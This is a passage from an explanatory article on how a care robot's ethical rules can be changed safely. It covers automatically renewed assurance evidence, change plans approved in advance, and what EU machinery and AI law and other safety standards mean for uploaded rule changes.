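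ENTRUST was demonstrated with proof-of-concept software for an underwater vehicle that monitors the ocean and for a financial trading service. Neither system had ethical rules to replace. For the care robot, the same approach could use each day's logs to renew the evidence about how fast nurses answer alerts. It could not supply the physicians' reason for deleting the REM clause, because that reason is a judgement about patients' interests.

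More recently, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) automated the production of evidence from stored checks, but the checks apply to design models. In their research agenda to 2030, Sartaj and colleagues still list tracing requirements through each adaptation as an open challenge. They expect researchers to need both this and verification that works for large systems before robots can safely update their requirements during operation.

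The main objection to automatic renewal is that it can make a false assumption look well supported. Suppose a software update makes the smartwatch report a normal glucose level whenever its sensor fails. Nurses still answer 99% of the alerts they receive, so the program renews the emergency claim every night. But the robot never sends an alert for a patient whose sensor has failed, so those cases are missing from the data. An argument on paper would contain the same false assumption, but the recent date and high percentage on an automatically renewed claim might discourage people from questioning it.

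Supporters of dynamic assurance can reply that a better system would monitor the assumptions too. The centre could compare the watch with finger-prick tests, which measure glucose independently. This helps but takes time. If the watch misses 10% of low readings, the centre would need 44 low finger-prick results for a 99% chance of catching at least one miss, and low readings may be rare.

The reply also works only for assumptions someone has written down. Nobody would have monitored the nurse's visits to sleeping patients, because nobody knew the case relied on them. The centre should therefore let software renew measurements but have people review the structure of the argument after every rule change and at fixed intervals. If the data for a claim stop arriving, the software should mark the claim as unsupported rather than keep the last good result.

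### Approving changes in advance

The centre can also save work by having a whole range of changes approved before the robot enters service. For example, the manufacturer might let physicians add, delete or reorder clauses in the mealtime rule under these conditions:

- The new rule uses only conditions and actions that the robot already has.
- The fixed rules stay the same.
- The time limit for waking a patient is between two and eight minutes.
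- The conflict check and a stated list of proofs succeed.

If the list of proofs includes "never wake a patient in REM sleep", the physicians' deletion of the REM clause fails the test and needs full approval. The manufacturer and the centre therefore have to decide in advance which guarantees physicians may give up.

Regulators already use this approach for medical software. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the United States Food and Drug Administration invites makers of AI-enabled medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

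Small changes can still add up to a large one. One edit might raise the waking limit from five minutes to eight, and another might add several routine messages to the nurse. Each could be harmless alone, but together they could leave an at-risk patient waiting behind routine messages. The engineers should therefore compare each new rule set with the version that received full approval, as well as with the one it replaces.

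### The EU's machinery rules

In the European Union, a robot with moving parts generally counts as machinery. As of October 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies, but *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace it on 20 January 2027.

Several of the regulation's requirements affect replaceable rules, including one on the control system. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the robot's safety functions in a risk assessment, and must prevent operators and the robot itself from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. Operators include anyone who adjusts the machine, such as a nurse who changes a time limit. A manufacturer that lets the centre upload any rule, with no locked rules or verified ranges, would therefore have difficulty complying.

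The regulation also requires a machine to be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, including authorised ones. A log of interventions and of uploaded versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

The REM clause may not count as safety software, but the hypoglycaemia rule might. The centre should log every rule file the same way so that it doesn't have to decide this for each upload. It should also keep its own record of the reasons and approvers, because the regulation doesn't require these. The five-year log exists only to prove conformity to the authorities, so the centre shouldn't assume it can use the log for its own investigations.

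Stricter requirements apply to "self-evolving" behaviour. A machine that changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs its safety functions, data about its safety-related decisions must be kept for a year. If the safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour through machine learning, the manufacturer also needs an assessment by an independent body.

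A robot that only follows uploaded rules doesn't evolve by itself, so these extra requirements probably don't apply to its enforcer. They could apply if the centre let a learning system use the robot's records to revise safety rules.

### Is a new ethical rule a substantial modification?

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. The old Machinery Directive gave little guidance on what counts as one. As the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains, manufacturers, national bodies and safety experts had to judge for themselves which changes required a new assessment.

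The European Union has now defined the term. A physical or digital change made after the machine is sold or put into service is substantial if it meets all these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes certain new protection necessary: either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

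Most ethical rules would not meet the last condition. The following table applies the definition to four uploads, assuming the manufacturer planned for edits to the mealtime rule but not for the other changes.

| Upload | Effect on safety | Protection needed | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the REM clause | Little or no new risk of injury | None | No |
| Delete the hypoglycaemia alert | A patient may go without help | Restoring the rule, or perhaps a separate glucose monitor | Unclear |
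| Bring lunch on a high tray to patients who can't walk | The robot may tip over | Measures to keep it stable | Probably |
| Use the arm to help sleepy patients sit up | The arm may injure someone | A force limiter connected to the safety controls | Probably |

The hypoglycaemia alert shows a weakness in the definition of substantial modification when it is applied to ethical rules. Deleting the alert may be the most dangerous of the four changes, but it might not count as substantial, because the obvious remedy is to put the rule back, and that isn't a guard, a protective device or a stability measure. The deletion could count if a separate glucose monitor is a "protective device", which the regulation defines broadly as a device other than a guard that reduces risk. Official guidance may help. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, working groups on the guide to the regulation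 are covering both substantial modification and software as a safety component.

The first condition gives manufacturers a reason to plan for rule changes, but a sentence in the manual such as "customers may upload ethical rules" should not be enough. According to the regulation's introductory recitals, manufacturers should also assess the risks of software updates that they foresee when they sell the machine. A manufacturer that claims to have foreseen a type of rule change should therefore be able to show that it assessed the risks. A list of approved changes, like the one for the mealtime rule, would be good evidence.

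### Who takes on the manufacturer's duties

If a rule change is substantial, the person or organisation that carries it out counts as the manufacturer of the modified robot. The centre would normally be the manufacturer if its administrator uploads a rule that its physicians wrote. If the original manufacturer installs the rule at the centre's request, it keeps the manufacturer's duties. It is less clear who counts as the manufacturer if an outside specialist in SLEEC rules uploads the file, so the centre should settle this with the specialist beforehand.

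The centre would have to assess the robot's conformity with the regulation, prepare technical documentation and keep it for at least 10 years, and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies. It would also have to attach the CE marking, the symbol of conformity with EU law. It may not have the design files it needs for these tasks, so in practice it would depend on the original manufacturer's help. If the robot is part of a larger assembly of machines, the duties cover only the machines whose safety the change affects.

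An importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer, and takes on the manufacturer's duties, if it modifies a machine in a way that *might* affect compliance, even if the change isn't substantial. A dealer that adds its own ethical rules before delivering a robot should therefore have them assessed. A family that modifies its own robot for use at home does not become the manufacturer, however large the change.

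The centre is still responsible for looking after its patients properly even when a rule change isn't substantial, because the definition of a substantial change determines who has the manufacturer's duties, not whether the new rule is good.

### When the AI Act applies

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a change to a high-risk AI system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Unlike the definition for machinery, this one has no condition about guards or stability, so a change to an ethical rule could meet it more easily. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and whoever makes the modification becomes the system's provider.

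The act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system aren't substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A robot with uploaded rules doesn't learn in this sense, but its provider can still plan for rule changes in the original assessment, so they don't count as substantial.

However, these provisions no longer apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a separate part of the act's list of product laws. AI systems that are high-risk because they are machinery, or safety components of machinery, are now subject to only a few of the act's articles. The act's technical obligations do not apply to them, according to Eurogip's *Machinery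 Regulation 2023/1230*.

The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation itself. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. The list of provisions to reflect leaves out the act's articles on new assessments and on who becomes the provider. For robots that are only machinery, the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification, which refers to guards and stability, therefore still determines who has the manufacturer's duties.

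| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in its Annex III, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |
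| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The care robot may still fall under the full AI Act. Software that monitors glucose and warns of hypoglycaemia may be a medical device, and the Omnibus left medical devices in the part of the list where the act's requirements apply. If the software also needs an independent assessment as a medical device, it can be a high-risk AI system.

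A new rule could also change the robot's legal category. Suppose the centre adds a clause about patients who are "highly distressed" and uses heart rate to detect this. The AI Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use, whether or not the system is part of a machine. The clause's status would depend on whether the robot infers an emotion or only a physical state such as pain or tiredness. The centre should ask a lawyer before it uploads a rule that requires the robot to infer something new about a person.

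The enforcer might also not count as an AI system under the act. The act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, but the Omnibus's list of AI technologies includes symbolic AI and expert systems. An enforcer that looks up an obligation in a file is probably excluded, while a system that reasons from general principles to new conclusions probably isn't.

If a high-risk robot covered by the full act is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, its operators generally don't have to follow them until its design changes significantly. Uploading a major new rule set after August 2028 could therefore make those rules apply to an older robot for the first time. Deleting one clause about REM sleep seems unlikely to count as a significant design change, but the Omnibus doesn't give a test for this.

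### Vehicle updates and robot standards

Road vehicles have more detailed rules for software updates. United Nations Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires a vehicle manufacturer to have a certified system for managing updates. The manufacturer must identify the software versions that matter for a vehicle's approval and check whether an update affects that approval. It must also document each update and protect it from tampering.

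The regulation also requires the vehicle to have enough power to complete an update, and to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if the update fails. If installing an update while driving would be dangerous, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the installation.

The regulation doesn't apply to care robots, but the centre could adopt most of these measures. It would have to adapt the measure for failed updates, because a parked car is usually safe, but a robot that stops at lunchtime may leave patients without alerts.

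Robot safety standards concentrate on physical hazards. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers the hazards of personal care robots, including those from contact, loss of stability and incorrect autonomous decisions. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Neither gives a procedure for replacing ethical rules during operation. Designers who follow BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, identify ethical harms such as loss of privacy or dignity and reduce the risk of each. The guide could help the centre decide which claims belong in its assurance case.

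IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, may be the most useful one for the change itself. It requires engineers to analyse the effects of a change before they modify safety software, and the analysis determines how much they must verify again. For the most critical software, they may have to validate the whole system again. The centre's different levels of approval for different types of ethical rule follow a similar principle.
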